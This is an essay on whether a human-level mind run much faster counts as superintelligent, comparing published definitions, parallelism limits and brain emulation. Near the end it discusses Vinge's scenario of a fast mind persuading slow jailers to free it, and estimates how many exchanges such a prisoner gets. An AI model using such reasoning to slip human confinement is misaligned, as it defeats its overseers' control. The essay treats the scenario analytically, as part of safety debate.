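# Is a Faster Mind a Superintelligent One? Speed, Adaptability and the Definition of Superintelligence

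## Speed, ability and adaptability: the terms of the question

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Suppose a computer runs a copy of a woman's mind a million times faster than her brain did, with no other improvements. The copy knows what she knew, reasons as she did and makes the mistakes she would have made, but it does about a thousand years of thinking in a working day. Writers on the subject disagree over whether such a copy would be a superintelligence or an ordinary mind with a great deal of time.

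The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate, described a mind sped up by a lower factor, ten thousand. In a passage from the book quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), such a mind reads a book in a few seconds, writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and watches a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. The teacup figure is somewhat too long, since a fall of one metre takes just under half a second, or about an hour and a quarter at that factor. An ordinary scholar could do everything on the list given enough time. The disagreement stems from this, because some readers will conclude that the fast mind has no new ability, while others will answer that nobody ever has a thousand years to work.

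A faster mind might not be more adaptable, that is, better able to learn what a new problem requires and change its approach accordingly. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, counts adaptability as an important part of intelligence and gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which played superbly but could do nothing else. Faster chips would have improved only its chess. A human mind is far more flexible to begin with, so an accelerated person is a harder case to judge.

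### What a speed-up changes

A speed-up, in the strict sense, makes a mind give the same responses to the same inputs, only sooner. The speed-up factor is how many times faster the mind runs than it did before. An accelerated mind is any human, animal or artificial mind that runs faster than it used to, with nothing else changed.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, treat a system as a state *x* that changes step by step under a fixed rule, *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input. The system produces an output *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system emulates the first if it follows the same rule *f* and so produces closely similar outputs from the same inputs. Here *t* counts steps, and the equations don't specify how many seconds a step lasts. Speeding the system up by a factor of *k* divides the length of every step by *k* without changing *f* or *g*.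 Sandberg and Bostrom therefore count an emulation as successful if its behaviour matches the original's, "possibly with a speed difference".

Speeding up a mind has a noticeable effect only relative to something that keeps its original speed. Hutter points out that if the mind and its whole environment speed up together, their interactions don't change, and without an outside clock there is no net effect. He then asks whether the faster of two programs with identical input-output behaviour is more intelligent. He gives no simple answer and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

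A year has about 8,766 hours, so a mind sped up by a factor of 1,000 experiences a year, called a subjective year, in about 8.8 hours of real time. At a factor of 1,000,000, it experiences a thousand subjective years in the same 8.8 hours. Each takes about 32 seconds, which the essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* rounds to thirty. Any wait for the outside world also feels longer to the mind by the same factor.

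| Speed-up factor | Real time for one subjective year | Subjective wait for a one-day experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 2,700 years |

### One fast mind and many copies

A thousand times the computing power that one mind needs could run either one mind at 1,000 times normal speed or a thousand copies at normal speed. Both arrangements produce a year of thought in total after 8.8 hours. But each copy has thought for only 8.8 hours, while the fast mind has had a full year in which each idea could build on the one before.

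How much extra processors help depends on the task. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) contrasts adding up a long list of numbers with calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another. The addition can be split among many processors, which sum pairs of numbers, then pairs of the results, and so on. Adding 1,024 numbers takes one processor 1,023 additions in a row, but enough processors working together can do it in ten rounds. The three-body calculation cannot be split this way, because the bodies' positions at each moment depend on their positions just before. A task's critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and extra processors cannot shorten it.

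Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, quantifies the penalty. If a fraction *s* of the work must run in sequence and *n* workers share the rest perfectly, the job finishes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times faster. With a tenth of the work in sequence, a thousand copies finish about 9.9 times faster, and adding more copies can never make the speedup reach ten. A single mind running 1,000 times faster finishes the job 1,000 times faster, provided it never has to wait for anything outside itself.

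*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives an everyday example. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, except that groups often bring a diversity of knowledge and approaches. It replies that one fast mind could try varied approaches one after another, but this assumes that the mind can change its approach, which is the capacity in doubt. Copies of one person wouldn't supply much diversity at first either, since they would all begin with her habits. Hutter adds that using more computing power to run more individuals doesn't speed up any of them and leaves each one's intelligence bounded, even if the society as a whole invents faster.

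### Whole brain emulation

The standard example of a mind that someone could speed up is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In the procedure Sandberg and Bostrom outline, researchers scan the brain's structure, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model. They must know how the brain's small parts respond to one another, but they need little understanding of how the whole produces thought, so they could build a fast mind without knowing how to make a better one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, require that an emulation reproduce the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on a woman's diary can imitate her style, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one.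 An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Nobody has emulated a human brain at any speed. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, but the largest piece of human brain they have imaged in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away. Present hardware struggles to run even simplified models of mammalian brains in real time, so a person running a million times faster is for now a thought experiment.

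### Three limits on adaptability

A thousand years of thought would do little to help a mind that cannot adapt to its problem. A mind can fail to adapt for different reasons, and extra speed does not affect them all in the same way.

A fast mind may still be unable to form the concepts that a problem needs, like the dog's mind that Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, imagined running at high speed. Hutter likewise argues that speed does not explain why humans are more intelligent than dogs, or dogs than worms, though he admits that nobody can say exactly what does. If a mind cannot form a concept at all, more time will not help. It is much less clear whether humans face such a barrier than whether dogs do. People invent notations, write down half-finished ideas and return to them, and a mathematician may spend years acquiring a concept that she could not have grasped at the start.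 During those years, an observer may be unable to tell whether she is slow or incapable of grasping it.

A mind may also have stopped learning. This can happen in an emulation, because a model can reproduce a brain's activity without reproducing how experience changes the brain. On Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder of success, one rung requires basic activity typical of the species, such as a waking state, and only the next requires the full range of human learning. Zanichelli and colleagues grade the same property on two scales. One runs from a completely static network to a network whose connections grow and disappear as they do in life. The other, the learning horizon, runs from no learning, through learning over seconds and days, to learning over years. A static emulation running a million times faster than a human brain would know no more after a thousand subjective years than it did at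 the start. The cause would be the static model rather than the speed, since an accelerated mind learns if its original did. But no human brain has run for much more than 120 years, and nobody knows whether one would keep learning for a thousand.

A mind may be able to learn and form the right concepts but still lack information from outside. Speeding it up makes this shortage worse, at least from its own point of view, because inputs still arrive at the world's pace. The fast mind sees far less per subjective hour than the original did, so the "same inputs" condition in the definition of a speed-up no longer holds. Sandberg notes that a sensor taking *f* samples a second collects only 1/*f* of each second's light in each sample, so a fast observer finds the world dim and noisy. Limbs and machines also respond late to its commands. He warns that fast decisions may rest on little data. Hutter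 is more hopeful, because an agent that outpaces its environment can reflect more on each observation, which should improve its decisions, though he suspects a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

The strength of that limit depends on the problem. A mathematical proof may need no new data from outside, while a drug trial must wait to see whether patients recover. A fast simulated world only partly removes the limit, since Hutter observes that its inhabitants would find it hard or impossible to discover new physics. The case for speed is therefore strongest where a mind still learns, can grasp the problem and already has the data.

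### Definition, effects and successors

People who argue about fast minds often fail to separate three questions that can have different answers. One is whether speed alone meets the definition of superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, assumes at the outset, without argument, that speed and intelligence are independent concepts, so that making a mind faster with no other relevant change does not make it more intelligent. Bostrom counts a sufficiently fast human-level mind as one form of superintelligence. The two could agree on every fact about such a mind and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent.

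In some fields, a fast mind might have the same effects as one that thought better, because a result can be valuable merely for arriving in time. Sandberg cites Japan's earthquake warning system, which detects a tremor and stops trains before the shaking reaches them, and the airbag controller that decides within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire. The same calculation a minute later would be useless. Yet nobody would call an airbag controller intelligent, so large effects are poor evidence of intelligence. Refusing to call a system intelligent does not reduce its effects, either. Chalmers makes a similar point that machines whose outputs appear superintelligent will transform the world whether or not they are "truly" conscious or intelligent.

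The remaining question is whether a fast mind would soon lead to a better one. Chalmers distinguishes two processes. In a speed explosion, machines of human-level intelligence design faster processors, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave the arithmetic. If speed doubles every two subjective years, the first doubling takes two real years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would in theory have passed every finite bound, though physical limits would stop the process earlier. In an intelligence explosion, each generation designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers holds that either could happen without the other. To combine them, he supposes that each new machine is ten per cent more intelligent and twice as fast.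 The gain in intelligence is a separate assumption that does not follow from the doubling of speed. In 2010 he also thought that the main obstacle to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms, and that faster hardware would not remove it.

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's view that the different forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but that each could eventually produce the others. If so, whether a fast mind counts as superintelligent might not matter for long in practice. But a fast mind that produced another form of superintelligence would not gain that form's abilities by doing so.

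No one has sped up a human mind, so the evidence is indirect. Published definitions and thought experiments mainly help clarify what "superintelligence" means. Formal theory can show which problems can be solved with more computation, and studies of how designers test and revise their work show where they must wait for real-world results. Psychologists have measured how closely mental speed correlates with reasoning ability in people, and biologists have compared species. AI systems come closest to a direct test, because researchers can give the same model more computing time or more attempts and count how many new problems it solves.

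## What published definitions of superintelligence require

In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked an email list whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence just by running fast enough. He thought both could, given the right program to follow. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation by hand, and Bostrom suggested, half in jest, that trained poodles could too. But the intelligence would then come from the program, which the brain only executes. It is harder to say whether a person or a dog would be superintelligent if they kept thinking in their usual way, but a million times faster.

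Every definition below that sets a threshold excludes the fast dog, because each requires at least human-level ability over a wide range of tasks, which the dog never reaches. The definitions differ on whether the fast human qualifies.

### Surpassing the best human minds

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the earliest of these definitions in 1965, and Chalmers quotes it in full. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so the definition already requires an ultraintelligent machine to be able to design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

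Whether the fast copy of a woman meets Good's definition depends on what "surpass" means. If it means producing better work, she gains nothing immediately from the speed-up, since the same brief and the same amount of thought would lead her to the same design as before. If it includes producing the same work sooner, she surpasses everyone at whatever she already does as well as the best. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires better work, because it depends on machines improving with each generation. She might still produce better work by revising a draft thousands of times before a rival had finished reading the brief, provided her revisions kept improving it. Good's definition also requires surpassing the cleverest person in each activity. No single person is the best engineer, composer and lawyer at once, so she would have to learn most of these trades after the speed-up.

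*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is far smarter than any human in almost all fields, and it specifically mentions social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. Scientific creativity is close to the ability to generate solutions to new problems. Speed does not obviously improve any of the three. People gain wisdom partly by watching how things turn out, and a mind running a million times faster than a human's would see only about half a minute of world events in each subjective year. In conversation it would wait four or five subjective days for each word, although it could pause itself between words.

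Bostrom also wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This objection concerns speed, because scientists as a group can answer far more questions than any one of them, but only over months or years. In a similar example in *Superintelligence 5*, a shop chain responds to the theft of chewing gum no faster than the employee who sees the thief, because the company did its own thinking beforehand, when managers set up the procedures. Bostrom therefore already treated slowness as a possible disqualification in 1998, which sets a minimum speed but does not count extra speed towards superintelligence.

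### Does faster count as smarter?

Chalmers uses "superintelligence" only for what he calls AI++, an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also assumes that added speed alone is not added intelligence, so the fast copy does not qualify, however large the speed-up. But he stipulates this assumption, so it is not evidence against someone who uses the word differently.

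The stipulation is also hard to reconcile with another that Chalmers makes. To avoid disputes about consciousness, he measures intelligence wholly by a system's outputs and its dispositions to produce them. Most tests of outputs have a time limit. In a one-hour examination the fast copy has 114 subjective years, and she would surely answer questions she could not answer before. She would do no better than the original only if the examiner gave them both the same subjective time. That is a fair way to compare two minds, but a business rival or a military opponent would not give the slower mind the extra time.

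Chalmers's stipulation covers a speed-up "with no other relevant changes", which describes the copy only at first. After a century of subjective study, she knows far more than the original did and may reason by better methods. Someone who thinks that learned methods are part of intelligence could accept the stipulation and still say that she had become more intelligent, because the increase came from learning rather than speed.

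The computer scientist Yorick Wilks was also doubtful about speed. In a lecture that discussed Bostrom's ideas, Wilks (2019) argued that recognising patterns requires an efficient way to index and retrieve memories. He said engineers can always increase raw speed by adding processors in parallel, so he found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. He is right that faster hardware will not fix a program with poor retrieval. The argument has less force against an accelerated human mind, which already has good retrieval. It also makes speed sound easier to obtain than it is, since parallel processors cannot shorten a chain of steps that depend on one another.

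In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel took the opposite view. They counted both a faster clock and greater "depth of thought" (better mechanisms of thinking) as gains in intelligence, arguing that human-level thinking and creativity would be more effective a thousand times faster. They called human-level intelligence 1H, and used 1,000H for a level at which AIs make discoveries and inventions a thousand times faster than people do. If the whole factor came from speed, they wrote, an AI scientist at 1,000H could start the day with high-school physics and arrive at relativity by the end of it. The example is somewhat generous, because a day at that speed gives 2.7 subjective years, whereas Einstein left school in 1896 and published special relativity in 1905. Those nine years would take a little over three days at 1,000 times human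 speed, and under five minutes at a million times.

Loosemore and Goertzel's argument depends on the word "effective". A critic could object that a faster mind gets more done without becoming more intelligent, just as a courier who buys a motorcycle delivers more parcels without becoming better at finding addresses. Loosemore and Goertzel could answer that a faster clock, unlike a motorcycle, speeds up thought itself, and that the rate of discovery is what would change the world. On their account, speed multiplies an ability to design that must already exist. To start an intelligence explosion, an AI would have to understand its own design well enough to work in an AI laboratory. A machine capable only of general household work would not start one, and they allowed that some humans might not be able to either.

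### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives both a general definition and a division into forms, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote word for word. In general, a superintelligence is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It can take three forms:

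- A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, over many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind.

*Superintelligence 5* compares them to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

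The fast human qualifies as a speed superintelligence. Milan quotes Bostrom's remark that the simplest example would be a whole brain emulation on fast hardware, which is much the same case that Vinge had called "weak superhumanity". The fast dog does not qualify, because it cannot do all that a human intellect can do. Read strictly, that requirement could also exclude a fast human, since an emulation of one woman can do only what she can do, and she may be unable to write a symphony. Bostrom's choice of example suggests that he did not mean to exclude her for that.

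The speed form is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's general definition, which requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. A fast human-level mind has no ability that humans lack, so it meets the definition only if finishing the same work much sooner counts as greatly exceeding human performance. Bostrom's concept of performance therefore includes speed, unlike Chalmers's concept of intelligence.

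The minimum speed in the quality form has the same effect. Chalmers's definition would include a mind that reasons far better than any human but runs a thousand times slower, because he does not make intelligence depend on speed. As a single mind, it fits none of Bostrom's forms. If engineers ran it a thousand times faster, it would become a quality superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, although its reasoning had not changed. The minimum makes sense for identifying systems that could outdo people in practice, a natural aim for a book about the dangers of such systems, but it makes less sense as an account of what it is to be smarter.

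Trazzi and Yampolskiy applied the division to safety. They proposed limiting an AI's operations per second to the number a human brain performs, so that it could not become a speed superintelligence. They noted that such a machine could still be superintelligent in quality, so designers would have to limit its software too. They use "quality" more loosely than Bostrom does. They describe an AI with an offline copy of Wikipedia as qualitatively superintelligent, in the sense that it has direct access to all human knowledge, though anyone with a phone has nearly the same access.

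Bostrom thought the forms differ in which problems they can solve directly. Pollock's notes on the book titled *Superintelligence* reproduce a passage about problems that a quality superintelligence, "and perhaps" a speed superintelligence, could solve but a loosely organised collective could not. Many parts of these problems depend on one another and nobody can check the steps separately, so a group cannot divide up the work. The problems might also require new concepts too deep or complicated for present-day humans to discover or use. Bostrom suggested that some artistic creation, strategy and science might be like this, and perhaps philosophy, where he compared even the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

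Bostrom's "perhaps" covers two kinds of problem. A fast human could solve a problem that needs only a very long stretch of connected thought, while a crowd might not. But neither could solve a problem that needs a concept no human can form. Bostrom's definition of the speed form doesn't include a way to tell which kind a particular problem is.

### Campaigners, companies and lawmakers

Definitions written since 2025 mostly describe what a system must achieve. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A signatory writing in Asia Times used almost the same words and contrasted such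 systems with tools that are merely smarter. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), a post by Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes superintelligence as going far beyond human performance at all tasks.

Neither wording includes a time limit, so it is unclear under either one whether the fast human is superintelligent. She would outperform everyone on tasks with deadlines, such as the one-hour examination. On tasks without deadlines, she would do as well as the original person could with the same amount of thought, and after a few subjective centuries that might be very well. Speeding up the dog would help it only with tasks that a dog can already do.

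*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It could also order materials and direct experiments, which would give a fast mind information it could not get by thought alone, though thinking faster would not speed up the experiments themselves.

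American lawmakers have set a lower threshold. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI systems for government testing. It counts a system as an artificial superintelligence if it has three characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them. The system must be able to:

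- operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives;
- match or exceed human performance in most domains, including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour;
- potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The word "match" makes speed irrelevant to the second condition. An emulated person running at ordinary speed would satisfy it, and running a million times faster would not bring her closer to satisfying the other two. As software, she might be able to alter her own functions, and could then meet all three conditions without a speed-up. But the bill defines artificial intelligence as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. An emulated person chooses her own objectives, so a court might decide that the bill did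 not cover her.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence, with prison terms of up to twenty years. A system would count as a superintelligence if it could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Human-level systems would again meet the first test at any speed. Speed might matter to the second, because a system that could do months of thinking between its opponents' moves could succeed with a plan that would fail at human speed.

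A recent official use of the word sets no threshold of ability. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their own usage, while leaving existing legal definitions unchanged for now. An agency's ordinary fraud-detection software would presumably be called superintelligence. Because the order changes only what officials call these systems, it has no bearing on what a superintelligence must be able to do.

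### Outperforming tens of thousands of experts

*From AGI to ASI*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives the most demanding recent definition. It requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, whereas an artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only roughly match a median human on most cognitive tasks. The ASI requirement excludes specialized systems such as AlphaGo, which surpassed humans only at the board game Go.

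To make the comparison concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, and people who could use any future tool might build an ASI and let it do the task. An ASI must reliably outperform such a group, and it must also do the work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

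The fast human comes close on working time alone. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years supply 300,000 person-years of thought. To do that much thinking within the one-year limit, a mind must run at least 300,000 times faster than an ordinary human's. A mind running a million times faster would need less than four months, while one running a thousand times faster would need 300 years.

Even with enough working time, the fast human might not get better results than the experts. They bring thousands of specialities and can run many experiments at once, while she begins with one person's knowledge and has to wait for every result. If she kept learning, she could study each speciality in turn, and she would then have the advantage of losing nothing in communication between colleagues. But she is much more likely to succeed in pure mathematics than in drug development, and the definition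 requires success in virtually all domains.

Genewein and colleagues mention two other possible thresholds for superintelligence. They accept that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence between their AGI and their ASI. A fast human who mastered every field would meet that standard, although she would have reached it by learning. They also consider calling a system an ASI only if adding a large group of humans to it would make virtually no difference to its results. The fast human would fail that test as long as specialists knew useful things she had not yet learned. They prefer their main definition, partly because people would still have to use an ASI to produce things they find worthwhile.

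### An attempt at numbers

Some researchers have tried to replace phrases such as "far beyond" with measurements. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, does this for human-level AI rather than superintelligence. According to Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, the paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities. Processing speed is one ability on the list, alongside reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and others. *A Definition of AGI* compares an AI with well-educated adults on each ability, and strength in one cannot hide a severe weakness in another. The accelerated dog would fail this test despite scoring very high on speed.

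Chojecki's own scale borrows its name from Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use. It scores an AI from 0 to 1 on ten properties, including generality, planning, memory, self-revision and economic throughput, and combines the scores *x* into an index with weights *w*:

*C* = (∏ *x*^*w*)^(1/*W*), where *W* is the sum of the weights.

The index multiplies the scores for each property, so a zero on any property makes the index zero. Self-revision has the largest weight, 1.5, compared with 1 for most of the others. A system must pass six tests to reach the top level, AAI-5, which is superintelligence.

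One test compares the AI with teams of human experts on families of tasks. Its margin in each family is its average advantage in quality divided by the standard error of that advantage, with a suggested threshold of 2. Reaching the threshold shows that the advantage is real, but the advantage may still be small. If the AI averages 0.01 better on a scale from 0 to 1, and the differences between tasks have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 400 tasks give a margin of 2. The test therefore accepts an AI that is reliably but only slightly better than the experts, whereas other definitions require a superintelligence to be far better than people.

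Chojecki's formula for economic throughput mostly cancels out speed. It divides the number of tasks completed per hour at the required quality by the cost per hour, which gives tasks per dollar. For example, suppose a mind completes 10 tasks an hour at a cost of $100. If it ran a thousand times faster on hardware that cost a thousand times as much, it would complete 10,000 tasks an hour for $100,000, and its score would stay the same. Chojecki also measures self-improvement as the gain in the index per unit of resources rather than per month, so a system cannot appear better at improving itself merely by spending faster.

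The innovation test, by contrast, measures how many useful new tools the AI adopts per month and how often it successfully revises itself. A mind that could make one good revision a month at normal speed might make a thousand if it ran 1,000 times faster and the testing of each revision sped up equally. A dog's mind would still make none at that speed.

Chojecki scores a revision by how much it improves the AI, minus any improvement in an unchanged control system, and scales the result by how much of the proposing, implementing and validating the AI did without human help. In his example, an AI builds itself a new search index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the control rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The net gain is 0.04, which falls to 0.036 if the AI did 90 per cent of the work on its own. The procedure resembles a design cycle, in which a designer generates, tests and revises a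 candidate. But it measures how well an AI improves its own workings, and an AI could do that well without being good at designing bridges or medicines. The scale is also less definite than its formulas suggest, because whoever runs the assessment must choose several thresholds in advance.

### Eleven definitions compared

The table shows what each definition explicitly includes. A dash means the definition does not mention the property. The last column is about a human-level mind running a million times faster.

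| Definition | Speed | Breadth | Learning or adaptation | Designing or testing | Fast human qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | – | All intellectual activities | – | Designing machines | Depends on "surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Only through the conversation example | Practically every field | – | Scientific creativity | Doubtful |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Does not count | One overall measure | – | – | No |
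| Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011 | Counts as intelligence | All human forms of intelligence | – | Inventions; AI design | Yes, if able to do AI research |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Defines one form; minimum for another | Virtually all domains | – | – | Yes |
| U.S. Senate bill, 2025 | – | Most domains | Learning and adaptive behaviour | Modifying its own functions | Possibly, but at normal speed too |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | – | Essentially all cognitive tasks | – | – | Depends on time limits |
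| Suleyman, 2025 | – | All tasks | – | – | Depends on time limits |
| Chojecki, 2025 | Tasks per dollar; innovations per month | All tested task families | Memory and self-revision | Proposing, implementing and validating changes | Not from speed alone |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | About ten times faster than expert groups, or more | Virtually all tasks | – | – | Uncertain |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | – | Broad range of domains | – | – | Yes, but at normal speed too |

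Only two of the eleven definitions, those in the Senate bill and Chojecki's scale, mention learning or adaptation. These two and three others mention some kind of design, invention or self-modification. Of the five, only Chojecki's scale requires the system to test its own changes. The other six specify only how well a system must perform, or how far its intelligence must exceed a human's.

These counts depend partly on judgement. Someone who thinks "scientific creativity" is too vague to count as design would group Bostrom's 1998 definition with the other six. A definition can also require an ability without naming it. Learning is a cognitive task, so a system that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks must also learn better than they do. Good used the same reasoning to get from "all intellectual activities" to the design of machines.

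Leaving learning implicit makes the requirement easy to overlook. Evaluators cannot test every task, so they choose a sample, and a system may do well on the sample because it already knows how to do tasks of that kind. A static copy of a very learned person, running a million times faster but unable to form new memories, might pass a broad examination and then make no progress on a problem that took a week to understand. Unlike a definition that mentions only results, the Senate bill would at least alert evaluators to this weakness.

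### The charge that Bostrom shifts between meanings

Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argued that Bostrom's book uses the word "intelligence" in three senses without distinguishing them. Sometimes it means the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, sometimes a single measurable quantity, something like general mental effectiveness, and sometimes skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

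Fodor's main example is the argument for an intelligence explosion. Building AI is a cognitive task, so a machine that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks will be better at building AI. This step uses the first meaning. Bostrom then describes intelligence growing at a rate that depends on its current level, which requires a single quantity that can grow. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there may be no such quantity, and each skill might need its own improvements, in the right balance with the others. If intelligence is a single quantity, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be poor at designing AI.

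Fodor found a similar shift elsewhere in Bostrom's book. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be good at persuasion, hacking and research, which fits the view of intelligence as a broad collection of human skills. But Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Fodor thought this plausible only if intelligence means the narrow skill of planning, because a being with the full range of human abilities would also reflect on what its goals were worth.

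The best reply to the argument about growth came from a reader in the discussion below Fodor's essay. The reader called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve several abilities at once, with progress in each helping the others. The reader added that a few features of the human mind might account for nearly all of our reasoning ability. If so, a few improvements would have wide effects. The first point answers the claim that growth needs a single variable, but it shows only that growth without one is possible. If an AI became much better at mathematics but no better at choosing experiments, the experiments might soon limit its overall progress.

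After the reply, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is also easier to defend than his forecast. The definition compares performance in virtually all domains, which is Fodor's first meaning, and a reader can apply it without deciding whether intelligence is one thing or many. There is some evidence that the definition has changed, though. In 1998 Bostrom listed general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence must excel. In a passage that Pollock reproduces from the 2014 book, he separates wisdom from superintelligence, and describes a collective superintelligence that misjudges a few of the most important questions and ends in total collapse. A reader who combines the two texts will therefore get an inconsistent standard.

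How much speed helps the fast human depends on which of the three meanings is used. Speed lets her perform new tasks only if they have deadlines. It greatly increases her general effectiveness, if that means how much she achieves in a day. It improves her planning when she can work out the consequences of each option in advance, as in chess, but helps much less when she lacks information about what her opponents will do.

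Her case also avoids part of Fodor's objection. Speed is a single quantity, and a faster processor accelerates all of her abilities together, however those abilities are related. If she can design faster processors, the argument for a speed explosion does not depend on intelligence having only one dimension. But she would have to keep finding better designs, which requires the particular abilities that the speed-up left unchanged.

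## Thought experiments about accelerated minds

The fast dog thought experiment comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), as part of an argument that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. Vinge asked readers to imagine living under house arrest, with little news of the outside world, while their jailers thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years of their own time, he wrote, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free. Five years for the prisoners would be about two and a half minutes for the jailers.

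Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock, and he thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured only this. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than clock speed. He could not say precisely what it would be like, but the difference seemed to him profound. To illustrate it, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

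Weak superhumanity may be enough for an escape, but the prisoner is worse off than Vinge suggested. If a jailer takes ten seconds to read a message and react, she waits almost four subjective months to see the reaction. Five subjective years give her ample time to plan, but only about sixteen exchanges in which to learn whether the plan is working.

### The dog argument

Vinge left the dog as a question and trusted his readers to answer no. Getting from the dog to a conclusion about people takes five steps:

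1. Speeding up a mind gives it more time but does not change how it thinks.
2. Thinking as a dog thinks would never produce a human insight, however long it went on.
3. So a fast dog would have no human insights.
4. Some possible minds differ from humans as humans differ from dogs.
5. So a fast human would lack some of the insights that those minds could have.

The first step of the argument only restates what a speed-up is. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore hold either that enough dog thought could add up to a human insight, or that no mind could stand to humans as humans stand to dogs.

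Hardly anybody denies the claim about dogs, but the evidence for it is indirect. The several hundred million dogs alive today together live through a thousand years of dog life about every minute, without any sign of a human insight. But those years are split among separate short lives, each starting from nothing, and no single dog has ever lived for a thousand years. The claim is believable mainly because dogs don't seem to make progress toward human insight. After ten years among people, a dog has not got a tenth of the way to learning arithmetic, and nobody expects more from the next ten.

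Vinge conceded in brackets that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, though he dropped the remark from a revised version of the essay. On this view, the dog's brain lacks a certain organisation that similar tissue could in principle have. The concession also gives speed some value, since after the rewiring the same speedup would apply to a much better kind of thought.

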